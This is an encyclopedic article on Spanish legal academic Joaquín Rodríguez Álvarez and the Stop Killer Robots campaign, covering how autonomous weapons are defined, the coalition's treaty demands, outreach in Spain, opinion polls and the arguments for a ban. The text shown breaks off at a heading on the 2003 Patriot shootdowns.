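# Joaquín Rodríguez Álvarez and the Stop Killer Robots campaign in Spain

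## Who Rodríguez Álvarez is and what the campaign asks for

Joaquín David Rodríguez Álvarez is a legal academic at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB) who campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Campaigners and newspapers often call them killer robots. UN documents in English use the abbreviation LAWS, and Spanish texts use SAAL. Rodríguez Álvarez belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other specialists formed in 2009. He has also worked in Spain for Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that ICRAC helped to start. He does much of this work with Roser Martínez Quirante, who teaches administrative law at the UAB, also belongs to ICRAC, and co-supervised his doctoral thesis.

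### His posts and roles

Rodríguez Álvarez's academic work covers several subjects besides autonomous weapons. The Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's research portal lists his 2015 thesis, *La civilización ausente*, on technology, society and law in an age of uncertainty, and research lines that range from AI ethics and risk management to environmental law and the legal protection of animals. He directs a journal of animal law, and in 2024 he published an article on hunger as a weapon. According to an undated author note in the Catalan journal Revista IDEES, he also holds a master's degree in international relations with a specialisation in peace and security. In 2022 he was a *profesor asociado* in the Faculty of Law, which in Spain is a part-time teaching contract, not the senior post that "associate professor" suggests in English.

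Sources describe Rodríguez Álvarez's role in the campaign differently depending on their date and publisher. Revista IDEES called him "one of the promoters in Spain" of Stop Killer Robots. In their 2021 chapter *Ante el abismo del Armamento Autónomo*, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez described themselves as members of ICRAC and of the campaign, and as delegates at the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. They attended for civil society, and neither represented Spain. The title of coordinator in Spain comes from his own author note to *La sociedad civil ante el desafío del armamento letal autónomo* (2022), his history of the campaign for the journal *Papeles*.

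He appears to still hold these positions. ICRAC listed him as a member in November 2025, with UAB as his affiliation. The evidence for his university post is nearly as clear. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* places both him and Martínez Quirante in the Faculty of Law, and his portal profile was still online in May 2026, though without a job rank.

His title of coordinator is harder to confirm. The same annual report calls the two of them "campaigners". The coalition's grants to the Barcelona group suggest that they shared the lead or that it changed hands. He ran the 2021 grant alone as principal investigator, Martínez Quirante led both 2022 grants with him as a collaborator, and in 2025 he was her co-principal investigator on a grant that ended on 28 November. "Coordinator in Spain" is therefore best read as his title in 2022, while the most recent evidence supports calling him a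 "campaigner".

The coalition sponsored campaigners from ten countries to attend the CCW in Geneva in 2025, but none from Spain. Rodríguez Álvarez could still have attended through ICRAC, which also speaks there in its own name.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Suppose a soldier launches a small aircraft that carries a camera, a heat sensor and an explosive charge. Its software contains a target profile, which describes a target in terms of sensor data. In this case, the profile describes an object about as long as a tank, with a hot engine at the rear. The soldier sets a search area of ten square kilometres and a time limit of one hour, then turns to other work. Forty minutes later, the sensors detect something that fits the profile, and the aircraft dives into it. The soldier chose the profile, the area and the time limit, but nobody chose to strike that object at that moment or checked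 whether it was a tank or a large tractor.

The coalition's definition centers on that gap between activation and attack. Stop Killer Robots' *SKR Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary General* (2024) defines an autonomous weapon as one that detects a target and applies force to it based on sensor data, and that can do so for a period after activation without direct human approval. Sensor processing, rather than a person, then determines the specific object, exact time and exact place of the attack.

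A remotely piloted drone does not meet this test, however far away the pilot is, because the pilot watches the video and fires. Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez say the debate does not concern weapons under remote human control. When states first agreed to discuss the subject in 2013, most of them also wanted to leave out remote-controlled aircraft, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning*.

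Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently asked questions* distinguishes autonomous weapons from some similar systems. These include "approval based" systems, which recognise targets automatically but wait for an operator to approve each attack, and rifle sights that lock on to a target a person has chosen. It also excludes software that recommends targets, such as Israel's Lavender, on the ground that it processes data and doesn't apply force itself. The coalition still worries that people may trust such software's output too readily, and in 2025 it expanded its work to cover these tools. It also acknowledges that outsiders can rarely verify how much autonomy a weapon has, since a system that waits for approval may look exactly the same as one that doesn't.

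The definition does not require advanced AI. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* notes that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, within narrow limits on their type, running time and location. Campaigners fear the loosening of those limits. In March 2025, the coalition's frequently asked questions said there were no verified reports yet of weapons choosing a target and the moment of attack without human approval. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), an August briefing for governments, said that autonomous weapons "are now being deployed to the battlefield", and gave Ukraine as an example.

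Rodríguez Álvarez has not always used the term in the coalition's sense. The 2021 chapter proposes, as a rough guide, that an autonomous weapon moves independently, selects and fires on targets, and creates or modifies its own objectives. This test is much stricter than the coalition's, which would count a fixed gun turret that fires at whatever crosses its sensors as autonomous, even though the turret lacks two of the three traits. His 2022 article uses the term too broadly. It reports counts of about 130 to 300 autonomous systems worldwide, then explains that these include semi-autonomous ones such as the Reaper, a remotely piloted drone. Those totals shouldn't be taken as a count of killer robots.

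Governments have also had trouble defining these weapons. The coalition's executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, wrote in the 2025 annual report that no agreed definition existed. In September 2026 states took a step towards one. Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, reported a preliminary agreement on what lethal autonomous weapons are, under a headline critical of the UN for diluting control over them. Morales gives the number of countries as 168, while the machine-written summary in OECD's *128 Countries Agree on Non-Binding Framework to Regulate Autonomous Weapons* (2026) gives 128. The lower figure is more likely for a CCW text, since Stop Killer Robots puts a majority of that treaty's parties at 65, which implies a total of 128 or 129.

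### Meaningful human control

Campaigners want the law to require meaningful human control, meaning that a person should understand the use of force, decide on it and be able to stop it. As the coalition uses the phrase, it does not rule out all autonomous weapons, although it sounds as though it would.

Under Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies*, users control a weapon only if they understand both how it works and the specific setting where they mean to use it. Without both kinds of knowledge, they cannot predict its effects or make a real moral and legal judgement. The soldier with the anti-tank aircraft would have to know that a tractor can fit the profile and whether anyone is farming in those ten square kilometres. Limits on the area and duration of use also matter, because a prediction that holds for one hour over an empty plain may no longer hold the next day.

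Some designs make this impossible from the start. The coalition's examples are weapons whose operating area or running time nobody can limit, weapons whose target type or search area could change mid-mission without human approval, and technology that rewrites its own programming. It also raises a related worry about "black box" software, whose outputs nobody can explain.

The coalition's policy does not require a person to approve each strike. A weapon may select the individual target and still be under meaningful human control, provided that people have set tight enough limits and understand what will happen within them. Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez take a similar position. They want human control either beforehand, through legal and technical protocols that the system cannot ignore, or during the operation, through physical controls in the operator's hands. Read literally, this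 would allow a carefully programmed weapon to operate with nobody watching it, although elsewhere in the chapter they insist that people should keep making the decisions in war, with algorithms only in support.

### How the coalition arose

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, warned in *The Guardian* in 2007 about robots that would make their own decisions about killing. Two years later he founded ICRAC with Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow. A *New Scientist* report of 30 September 2009, kept on ICRAC's website, described the four as a robotics expert, a physicist, a bioethicist and a philosopher. They demanded an international treaty but had no mass organisation behind them.

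The organisation came from the disarmament movement. Representatives of seven NGOs met in New York on 19 October 2012 and agreed to form a campaign. Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* confirms the date. The seven were ICRAC, Human Rights Watch, Article 36, Mines Action Canada, the Dutch peace group IKV Pax Christi, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. Several of them had already worked for the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and in April 2013 the campaign held its public launch in London.

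Rodríguez Álvarez tells this story in his 2022 article. The outline is sound, but several dates are wrong. He dates a follow-up meeting of 40 NGO representatives to "20 April", but it took place the day after the 19 October meeting, so he plainly meant 20 October. He also says this gathering marked twenty years of the landmine ban treaty, which dates from 1997 and was then fifteen years old. In a footnote, he dates *Losing Humanity* to 2011, but Human Rights Watch (2013) gives its release date as 19 November 2012. He says Article 36 called for a ban in March 2011, following a Pax Christi report of May 2011. Stop Killer Robots' own timeline, *The story so far*, also places the report first, so the call must date from March 2012.

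His date for the launch, 22 April 2013, matters less. Stop Killer Robots describes an NGO conference on that day and puts the formal launch on the next, while Article 36's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* treats both days as the launch. None of these slips affects his argument, but the coalition's records are a better source to cite for the chronology.

The coalition grew from 48 member organisations in 23 countries at the end of 2013 to, by his count, more than 180 in 66 countries in early 2022. Stop Killer Robots reports 301 organisations in 76 countries for 2025, a rise of 10 per cent in a year. In 2025 it also completed its incorporation as a Swiss association, with a secretariat in Geneva. A steering committee of member organisations governs it. ICRAC has a seat on the committee, but this does not give Rodríguez Álvarez a position of his own.

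### What the coalition wants states to prohibit and to regulate

In 2013 the campaign called for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. Its demands have since become more detailed. Stop Killer Robots' *FAQ Treaty Elements* (2020) combined prohibitions with "positive obligations", meaning things that states must do. The policy still has the structure set out in *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), the campaign's guide for policymakers, which named two classes of weapon to prohibit and added a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force.

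| Type of system | What the coalition asks of a treaty |
|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control | Prohibit them |
| Autonomous weapons that target people | Prohibit them, even where a person has control |
| All other autonomous weapons | Regulate them: rules on predictability, on users' understanding, and on limits of time and place |
| Remotely piloted drones, systems in which a person approves each attack, and software that only recommends targets | Leave them outside this treaty |

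The second row is the most distinctive. The coalition holds that a machine that sorts people by sensor data turns them into objects, and that this wrongs soldiers as well as civilians, so better accuracy or closer supervision would not fix it. Under this wording, the anti-tank aircraft falls in the third row because its sensors search for vehicles. It would move to the second if it were given a profile of the human body to search for.

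The coalition wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest, and it says explicitly that it does not want a full ban. It argues that a ban would reach only the worst systems and leave the others without rules. People commonly use "killer robots" to mean any autonomous weapon, but the coalition now uses the term only for the two classes it would prohibit.

Rodríguez Álvarez's language is stricter than the coalition's. In 2022, after the coalition had adopted the mixed model, he wrote of a complete prohibition on the development, research and use of autonomous weapons, and warned that tactical and operational rules for them would amount to accepting their existence. Part of the difference is wording, because elsewhere in the article he limits the coalition's aim to "completely autonomous" weapons, which is close to the first row of the table. But he also treated regulation,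 which is half of what the coalition asks for, as a temptation to resist. His 2025 report with Pere Brunet still has "a ban on autonomous weapons" in its title.

States need a forum in which to negotiate a treaty. The CCW restricts or bans particular weapons through protocols, and its parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Since 2017 they have discussed autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva, which campaigners attend. The group had until the end of 2026 to draft the elements of an instrument, also by consensus. The First Committee is the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly in New York. It adopts draft resolutions by majority before the full Assembly votes on them. In November 2023 it passed its first text on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, whereas under the CCW's rules any of the five opposing states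 could have blocked it.

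## Building a coalition in Spain and informing the public

Campaigners need partners at home and a public aware of the problem before they can press a government for a treaty. In Spain, Rodríguez Álvarez and Martínez Quirante looked for both mainly in universities and existing peace organisations. They also had a book to present, *Inteligencia artificial y armas letales autónomas*, published by Trea in 2018.

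### The Madrid presentation

The two authors planned to present the book and the campaign on the same evening, 11 March 2019, at the Círculo de Bellas Artes, a cultural centre in Madrid. In ICRAC's programme, *Presentación de la Campaña Stop Killer Robots*, the book had the first half hour, from six o'clock. Five organisations then had an hour to present Stop Killer Robots, followed by an open discussion on the challenges of AI. Rodríguez Álvarez was a speaker and the event's only contact person, so he probably did much of the organising.

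The new book gave the little-known campaign a reason to hold an event where two academics could answer questions. Anyone the book persuaded could then join the campaign.

The five organisations were ICRAC, the Centre Delàs d'Estudis per la Pau (a peace research institute in Barcelona), the Catalan peace foundation FundiPau, CEIPAZ (a centre for peace education and research) and DEMOSPAZ (a human rights and peace institute at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid). The last two were useful allies for campaigners based in Barcelona because they were in Madrid, where the government and parliament sit.

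The programme is also a short campaign leaflet, in which the organisers urge all countries to back a ban on fully autonomous weapons through a treaty and national laws. They name the United States, China, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom as military powers moving towards more autonomous weapons. They don't mention Spain's policy, armed forces or arms companies, and they explain why they are worried without saying what readers should ask of the Spanish government. The speakers may have covered this, but the programme is only a plan for the evening, so it doesn't record what they said or how many people came.

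### What each partner brought

Rodríguez Álvarez wrote in 2022 that the work in Spain would have been impossible without the disarmament, peace and human rights movements. He named the Centre Delàs, CEIPAZ, the Basque peace research centre Gernika Gogoratuz, the peace research association AIPAZ, and the Spanish sections of Amnesty International and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). He also mentioned academics from universities in Barcelona, Madrid and the Basque Country. He presented the list as incomplete, and it does not include FundiPau or DEMOSPAZ.

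Of these partners, the Centre Delàs contributed the most research. Its members Tica Font and Pere Brunet wrote and spoke for the campaign, and its website carries much of the Spanish material. It also obtained funding from Sant Cugat del Vallès, a town near Barcelona, for a project against explosive, nuclear and autonomous weapons. The work included a report by Farrés, Brunet and colleagues, in *The Need and Possibility of Banning Explosive Weapons*. Rodríguez Álvarez had no part in that report. ICRAC contributed mainly the expertise of Rodríguez Álvarez and Martínez Quirante. The Basque groups organised events and published a book. FundiPau, CEIPAZ and DEMOSPAZ agreed to help present the campaign in Madrid, but it is unclear how much they did afterwards.

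### Universities as a venue and a target

On 31 May 2019, eleven weeks after the Madrid event, Rodríguez Álvarez was due to speak at a one-day event on cybersecurity and AI. His university's School of Prevention and Integral Security, where he also taught, held it in collaboration with the Ministry of Defence. The programme, Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *Jornada en Ciberseguridad e Inteligencia Artificial* (2019), lists him with Martínez Quirante and Ángel Gómez de Ágreda on a ninety-minute panel on autonomous weapons and the militarisation of AI. The organisers advertised military as well as academic experts, and invited students and security professionals.

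This was a university event that the campaign did not help organise. Its audience of security professionals was likely to include people who saw military uses for the technology, whereas the campaign's own events mostly took place among people who already opposed the arms industry.

The Basque events began with two online sessions on 14 May 2020, during the pandemic. The law faculty of the University of the Basque Country in San Sebastián hosted them, according to Gernika Gogoratuz's *Presentation of the "Critical Analysis of European Security and Defence" Campaign* (2020). Jokin Alberdi, who teaches constitutional and European Union law at the university and chairs Gernika Gogoratuz, was to introduce Martínez Quirante, Rodríguez Álvarez and Font. Each session lasted an hour and was open to the public. WILPF, ICRAC, the Centre Delàs and the antimilitarist group Bake-ekintza collaborated.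 The campaign's title sounds more like that of a university course, so Alberdi may have built the sessions into his teaching.

A larger event followed on 18 and 19 November 2020, when Gernika's annual antimilitarist conference focused on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots co-organised it with Gernika Gogoratuz, the Basque branch of Engineers Without Borders and other local groups. The first day dealt with ties between universities and the arms industry. Martínez Quirante was to describe the campaign, and Rodríguez Álvarez's talk was titled "Salva tu Universidad de los Robots Asesinos" ("Save your university from killer robots"). The next speaker was from a group opposed to such ties at the Basque university.

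His title points to a second reason for working in universities. Besides offering rooms, students and credibility, they do research that arms companies can use. A campaigner there can ask staff and students to question a research contract, for example, which is easier for them than influencing negotiations in Geneva.

### The Red Gernika volume

The papers from that conference appeared a year later in *Paradigmas de la seguridad y prohibición de armas nucleares y autónomas*, which Alberdi Bidaguren and Oianguren Idigoras (2021) edited for Gernika Gogoratuz's Red Gernika series. The Basque government's development agency, the town council of Gernika-Lumo and Gernika Gogoratuz paid for the book. It covers three years of the conference, and only the last third of the book concerns autonomous weapons. The rest deals with subjects such as the war in Yemen, the militarisation of borders and Colombia's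 truth commission.

That mixture gave the campaign a local connection, which the Madrid leaflet lacked. The editors recall a firefighter who refused in 2017 to escort an arms shipment bound for Saudi Arabia through the port of Bilbao. They say Basque companies help build the Eurofighter aircraft and the Iris-T missile, and they suspect, without offering evidence, that some of these companies are now working on military AI. For a reader in Bilbao, the suspicion still connects a debate among diplomats to nearby factories and the public subsidies they receive.

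Alberdi and Oianguren also write that they are joining the movement to ban these weapons after getting to know Stop Killer Robots at first hand. This is unusually direct evidence that the outreach persuaded someone, although they were already organising against the arms trade and Alberdi had hosted the campaign's speakers the year before.

Rodríguez Álvarez begins his chapter with ecological collapse and capitalism, and quotes Murray Bookchin, Antonio Gramsci and Peter Kropotkin before he discusses autonomous weapons in any detail. An antimilitarist in Gernika might find this a natural introduction to the subject, but a conservative voter or an army officer who also dislikes the idea of machines choosing whom to kill would first have to accept many other political views.

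### Centre Delàs report 39 and the problem of definitions

Much of the Spanish partners' later writing draws on *Nuevas armas contra la ética y las personas* ("New weapons against ethics and people"), which Rodríguez Álvarez wrote with Xavier Mojal, Font and Brunet. The Centre Delàs published it in 2019 as its report 39. The subtitle, "Armed drones and autonomous drones", pairs a weapon already in wide use with one that was mostly still in development. Brunet later cited the report for the activist Medea Benjamin's argument that people who attack through a distant video camera become less aware of the harm they cause. That argument applies to remotely piloted drones, which the coalition leaves outside its proposed treaty. Treating the two kinds of drone together makes the danger easier to picture but may make the treaty's scope harder to understand.

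Brunet separated them more clearly in a later article, published in the same 2022 issue of *Papeles* as Rodríguez Álvarez's history of the campaign. Brunet, in *Componentes tecnológicos de la nueva militarización*, sorts military drones into five types:

- Remotely controlled drones, for which an operator chooses the target and orders the attack.
- Loitering drones, which roam over an area that the operator has marked out.
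- Swarms of dozens to thousands of small drones, which coordinate with one another and can carry on after losing some of their number.
- Semi-autonomous attack drones, whose software proposes a target and gives the operator a limited time to accept or reject it.
- Autonomous armed drones, whose software identifies a target and attacks without consulting anyone.

In the list, "loitering" and "swarm" describe how drones search or move, while the other three labels describe who decides on the attack. Brunet recognises that these categories overlap, since an armed loitering drone may be remotely controlled, semi-autonomous or autonomous. Whether the software waits for the operator's answer may also depend on a setting. Brunet gives the example of Israel's Harop drone, which can operate in a controlled or an autonomous mode depending on the software its users activate.

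Font (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial y armas autónomas*, distinguishes automatic from autonomous weapons differently than the coalition does. For Font, an automatic weapon follows precise rules that people have written, whereas an autonomous one relies on a deep-learning network, which develops its own model from large amounts of data and whose errors nobody can fully trace. Font therefore counts the sentry guns on the borders of South Korea and Israel as automatic, even though they can fire without a human order, while the coalition would call them autonomous.

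This is a problem for a campaign that wants to inform people, because a student who learned Font's version could reasonably conclude that the proposed treaty leaves out simple sensor-triggered guns. Font's distinction does explain why machine learning adds to the danger, but it would work better as a description of one kind of autonomous weapon than as a definition of them all.

The partners also wrote for the general public. In 2021, Brunet, Font and Rodríguez Álvarez wrote eighteen questions and answers on killer robots, which the campaign, the Centre Delàs and the UAB published jointly. Revista IDEES published an essay in Catalan by Rodríguez Álvarez and Martínez Quirante on the "dark side" of AI. They approach the subject through personal data, free online services and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, topics likely to be more familiar to readers than a weapons convention. Rodríguez Álvarez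 wrote in 2022 that the campaign had also attracted growing media interest, but he named no newspaper or broadcaster.

### Whom the campaign reaches

Font described the strategy in an undated interview with Xarxanet, a Catalan news site for non-profit organisations. The campaigners tried to raise awareness in Spain, mainly at universities and especially in faculties of law and computer engineering. They also met members of parliament. The choice of faculties makes sense because some computing students will build autonomous weapons and some law students will advise on whether they are legal.

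Universities also help the campaign reach young people, the group it most needs to persuade, though the campaigners may not have intended this. In the 28 countries that the polling company Ipsos surveyed in late 2020, opposition to autonomous weapons averaged 54 per cent among people under 35 and 69 per cent among those aged 50 to 74. Font told Xarxanet that young people's fascination with technology made the subject harder to discuss.

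Lectures and peace conferences draw mostly people who choose to attend, so they are a poor way to reach people with no link to a university, supporters of higher defence spending, or workers whose jobs depend on arms contracts. Peace groups also bring other causes to the coalition. The editors of the Gernika volume want to end the production and trade of all arms, which goes much further than a treaty on one class of weapon. Relying on existing networks was still probably the right way for a small group with little money to start. Convincing people outside those networks would take different speakers and perhaps a narrower message.

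### What the polls show

In his 2022 article, Rodríguez Álvarez wrote that more events and media interest had made the public better informed, and that Ipsos surveys reflected this by showing an "overwhelming" majority for a ban. He dated the survey he cited to 2 February 2022, but Ipsos had published it a year earlier as *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021).

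Ipsos interviewed 20,505 adults online in 28 countries, about 1,000 of them in Spain. It first explained what lethal autonomous weapons are and how they differ from current drones, then asked how people felt "about the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war". On average, 61 per cent were opposed, 21 per cent were in favour and 17 per cent had no opinion. Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong* puts opposition in Spain at 66 per cent and rounds the average up to 62 per cent. Ipsos gives a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points either way for a sample of about 1,000.

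Two thirds is a clear majority, though "overwhelming" overstates it. The survey also included no question about a ban. A person can dislike a weapon and still doubt that a treaty would work, or want their own country to have the weapon if its enemies do.

Another poll supports Rodríguez Álvarez better than the one he cited. In October 2019 YouGov asked people in ten European countries whether their country "should work towards an international ban" on these weapons. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that 73 per cent overall said yes, and 77 per cent in Spain, so he was broadly right about what Spaniards wanted. The campaign commissioned both polls, and neither question mentioned any possible disadvantage of giving up the weapons, which may have raised the figures somewhat.

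| When people in Spain answered | Question | Result in Spain | Average of all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2018 (Ipsos) | Use in war | 65% opposed | 61% opposed |
| October 2019 (YouGov) | Work towards a ban | 77% in favour | 73% in favour |
| November–December 2020 (Ipsos) | Use in war | 66% opposed | 61% opposed |

His claim that the polls reflected greater public knowledge is much weaker. The first row comes from Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019), a survey that finished three months before the Madrid presentation. 65 per cent of Spaniards were already opposed. Two years later, after the events in Madrid, Barcelona and the Basque Country, the figure was one point higher, well within the margin of error.

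Spanish opinion on these weapons barely changed across the three surveys. Ipsos first asked about them in January 2017, and Human Rights Watch (2019) listed the 14 countries where opposition grew between then and late 2018. Spain was not on the list, so by elimination it was one of five countries where opposition fell by a point or two.

The surveys could not have measured what people already knew about the weapons, because the interviewers explained them before asking about them. Someone who had never heard of a killer robot could still count as an opponent. Font had the impression that Spanish society was not aware of the problem, and that the use of AI for killing was not yet among its concerns. This is compatible with 66 per cent opposition, because people can oppose something when a pollster asks and never think about it otherwise. Governments can easily ignore opinions of that kind.

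A few seminars and reports could hardly shift a national poll, but they may still have mattered a great deal to the people who attended or read them. Rodrigo Andrés Méndez Bocanegra, a Colombian diplomat who wrote a chapter in the Gernika volume, proposes a more useful test, which is to look for changes in the international agenda, in what states say and do, in official procedures, and in the policies of companies and other targeted actors. One of his examples is the phrase "meaningful human control", which he traces from a 2014 briefing by the British NGO Article 36 to a German discussion paper a year later. He counts at least 160 uses in states' speeches under the CCW between 2014 and 2020. For the Spanish campaign, similar evidence would be a party, a ministry or a university that changed its position after hearing from the campaigners.

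## Making the case for a ban and answering objections

Rodríguez Álvarez makes his shortest case for a ban in his 2022 article, where he groups the reasons as legal, ethical and technical, then adds the danger of an arms race. Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez give the ethical reasons more space in their 2020 essay for Revista IDEES, *El lado oscuro de la Inteligencia artificial*. Araya Peralta, whose name appears beside theirs, is not an author. She illustrated the issue, according to IDEES's short biography, *Araya Peralta*.

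Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez make the case at greatest length in their Spanish book, *Inteligencia artificial y armas letales autónomas* (2018). They reworked it in English as *Towards a New AI Race* (2019), where they signed some chapters separately. Rodríguez Álvarez wrote the chapter on technology and society, and Martínez Quirante wrote the one on dignity, administrative law and small drones. Parts of the joint essay follow her chapter closely, so several arguments credited to both are probably hers.

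### The legal argument

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers and military objects from civilians. It also forbids attacks likely to harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful.

Rodríguez Álvarez says that autonomous weapons cannot guarantee compliance with this law, now or in the foreseeable future, except perhaps in a few tightly defined circumstances. He considers them less predictable than other weapons, and says that in most cases nobody can trace how they reach a decision. Both problems would also weaken the review. Engineers can learn how far a shell tends to stray by firing it a hundred times, but software that recognises a hundred tanks in a test might still miss the next one because of snow on the turret. A reviewer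 who can't tell what the software was responding to has little way of predicting such a failure.

Most of his legal paragraph follows the foreword that Noel Sharkey wrote for Martínez-Quirante and Rodríguez-Álvarez almost word for word. Rodríguez Álvarez added the point about tracing decisions. The article leaves out Sharkey's examples of the exceptions, which are a drone sent to fixed coordinates in place of a cruise missile and a weapon used against military objects. The second exception is large, since it could cover radars, warships and tanks. The legal argument is therefore much stronger against weapons that search for people in a town than against those that search for ships at sea.

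An opponent of a treaty can reply that existing law is enough. If a weapon cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian, using it in a town is already illegal, and the commander who sends it there can already face trial. In his 2019 chapter, Rodríguez Álvarez quotes at length, without objecting, a passage that comes close to this view. It recommends that states share information on how they review weapons, let others watch demonstrations and agree on a code of conduct. It also recommends that weapons that roam widely have human supervisors, and that they hold fire or return if they lose contact. The passage concedes that none of this would stop autonomous weapons. The choice of passage is odd because Rodríguez Álvarez later warned against settling for rules of use.

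He answers that when civilians die in a war crime, someone must be held liable under the law, and an autonomous weapon makes that person hard to find. He considers this a stronger argument than the Martens clause, an 1899 provision that keeps people under the protection of "the laws of humanity" and the public conscience where no treaty covers a case. Campaigners like the clause, but he concedes that courts have not drawn new, independent rights from it and that "public conscience" is vague.

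The argument about responsibility is partly right. A court could convict a commander who knowingly sent an indiscriminate weapon into a crowded street. There is a gap in responsibility when the programmer, the commander and the operator all acted reasonably and the weapon did something none of them foresaw. That can also happen with an ordinary bomb that has a faulty fin, but a less predictable weapon would make it more common. Strict rules on predictability would narrow the gap, as a ban would, so the argument supports new law but not a complete ban in particular.

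Sharkey has a better reason not to wait. He tells those who expect autonomous weapons to obey the law one day that nobody yet knows how to build such a machine. He compares the project with robot football, whose researchers hope to beat the human world champions by 2050. If they fail, their methods will still be useful elsewhere. But a state whose weapons programme fails will have spent its defence budget on machines that it may be tempted to use anyway, and it may loosen the rules to fit them, as Sharkey says happened with aerial bombing and submarine warfare.

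### Dignity and the soldier who never panics

Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez would ban autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. They accept that such weapons might produce better results on a cost-benefit calculation, but hold that killing by machine violates human dignity. They draw on Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who took from Kant the idea that people have a right to be treated as unique and complete human beings, above all when their lives are at stake. They argue that a machine only simulates intelligence, so it cannot understand what a life is worth and its victim has nobody to appeal to.

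In her chapter of the 2019 book, Martínez-Quirante also cites a German court case. A 2005 law allowed Germany's armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner if it seemed to be heading for a building. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the law the next year because it treated the passengers as objects, as though they were part of the aircraft. Following the philosopher Patrick Lin, she says autonomous weapons would likewise reduce people to numbers. The comparison is imperfect because the German law concerned innocent passengers in peacetime, whereas the law of war already allows one soldier to kill another.

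The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case on the other side. As Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez report it, he argues that a robot can take greater risks than a person, can carry better sensors, and does not suffer from fear, anger or the usual errors of human judgement. He also argues that it might learn to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones reliably. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car because waiting could be fatal, while a robot can take that risk.

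They answer that these advantages may be real, but that many people have refused to press the button that would have killed others. They also recall the First World War, when soldiers in opposing trenches arranged truces without orders. This is a good reply when the danger is a criminal order, since a machine will not refuse one unless someone has programmed it to. It does little to answer Arkin's own example of the soldier who kills out of panic or revenge, and history has many such soldiers too.

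Arkin's argument also doesn't require a machine with morals, just as a speed limiter can keep a lorry under the limit without caring about pedestrians. The harder question is whether anyone can turn the law of war into rules a machine can follow. Martínez-Quirante's chapter is more useful on this question than the essay. She notes that an attack becomes unlawful if the target is surrendering or already out of the fight, and that recognising this takes an abstract, intuitive reading of the situation. Even a robot that never panics would have to tell whether a wounded man is reaching for a bandage or a rifle.

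The dignity argument would apply even to a perfect machine, because it doesn't depend on results. Its weakness is that it seems to condemn too much, since a soldier under artillery fire cannot plead with the gunner either. Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez would say that a person at least decided to fire, and that only a human making an informed decision recognises the value of the life being ended. That is a real difference, though a smaller one than their image of a victim before an executioner suggests. The argument also doesn't apply to a weapon that shoots down an empty missile, which helps explain why the coalition's strictest demand concerns weapons that target people. Martínez Quirante herself seems to waver, as at one point in her chapter she appears to allow machines that could take on human values and make war more humane.

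### Biased data and the 95 per cent figure

Rodríguez Álvarez builds the technical argument on two kinds of bias. "Machine bias" comes from the data. If developers train a face recognition system on too few pictures of black women, it will recognise black women badly, even if nobody intended it. "Automation bias" is people's tendency to accept a computer's suggestion because they assume it is more reliable than their own judgement.

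In their IDEES essay, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez write that a British NGO, "Big Brother is watching us", found that police face recognition systems at the "Candem" carnival were wrong 95 per cent of the time. The NGO is Big Brother Watch and the carnival is Notting Hill. Rodríguez Álvarez gave both names correctly in his 2019 chapter. He also correctly reported there that 95 per cent was the average for several police forces and that the result at Notting Hill was worse.

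Hudson (2018) reported in *Flaws in recognition technology could ‘change face of policing’* that the 95 per cent figure is the share of the system's "matches" that pointed to innocent people. It is not the share of all faces that the software misjudged. IAPP's *Investigation finds high level of inaccuracy from police use of facial recognition* reports that 2,451 of 2,685 matches in South Wales were false, or 91 per cent.

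A system can produce such a figure while getting most faces right. For example, cameras might scan 100,000 people, of whom ten are wanted. If the software spots all ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, the police receive about 110 matches, of which about 100 are false. Again 91 per cent of the matches are wrong, although the software correctly ignored 99.9 per cent of the innocent people.

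The 95 per cent figure helps the campaigners more when it is described correctly than it does in their own version. If a weapon attacks whenever it finds a match, the most important measure is the share of matches that are false, and that share will be high wherever fighters are rare among civilians. But the data are from 2016 to 2018, so the figure should not be used to describe what the systems can do now. The Blaze's *UK police face wave of backlash over live facial recognition tech* reports that the head of London's Metropolitan Police has since admitted that the early algorithm was limited, and says the technology has made "considerable progress".

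### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

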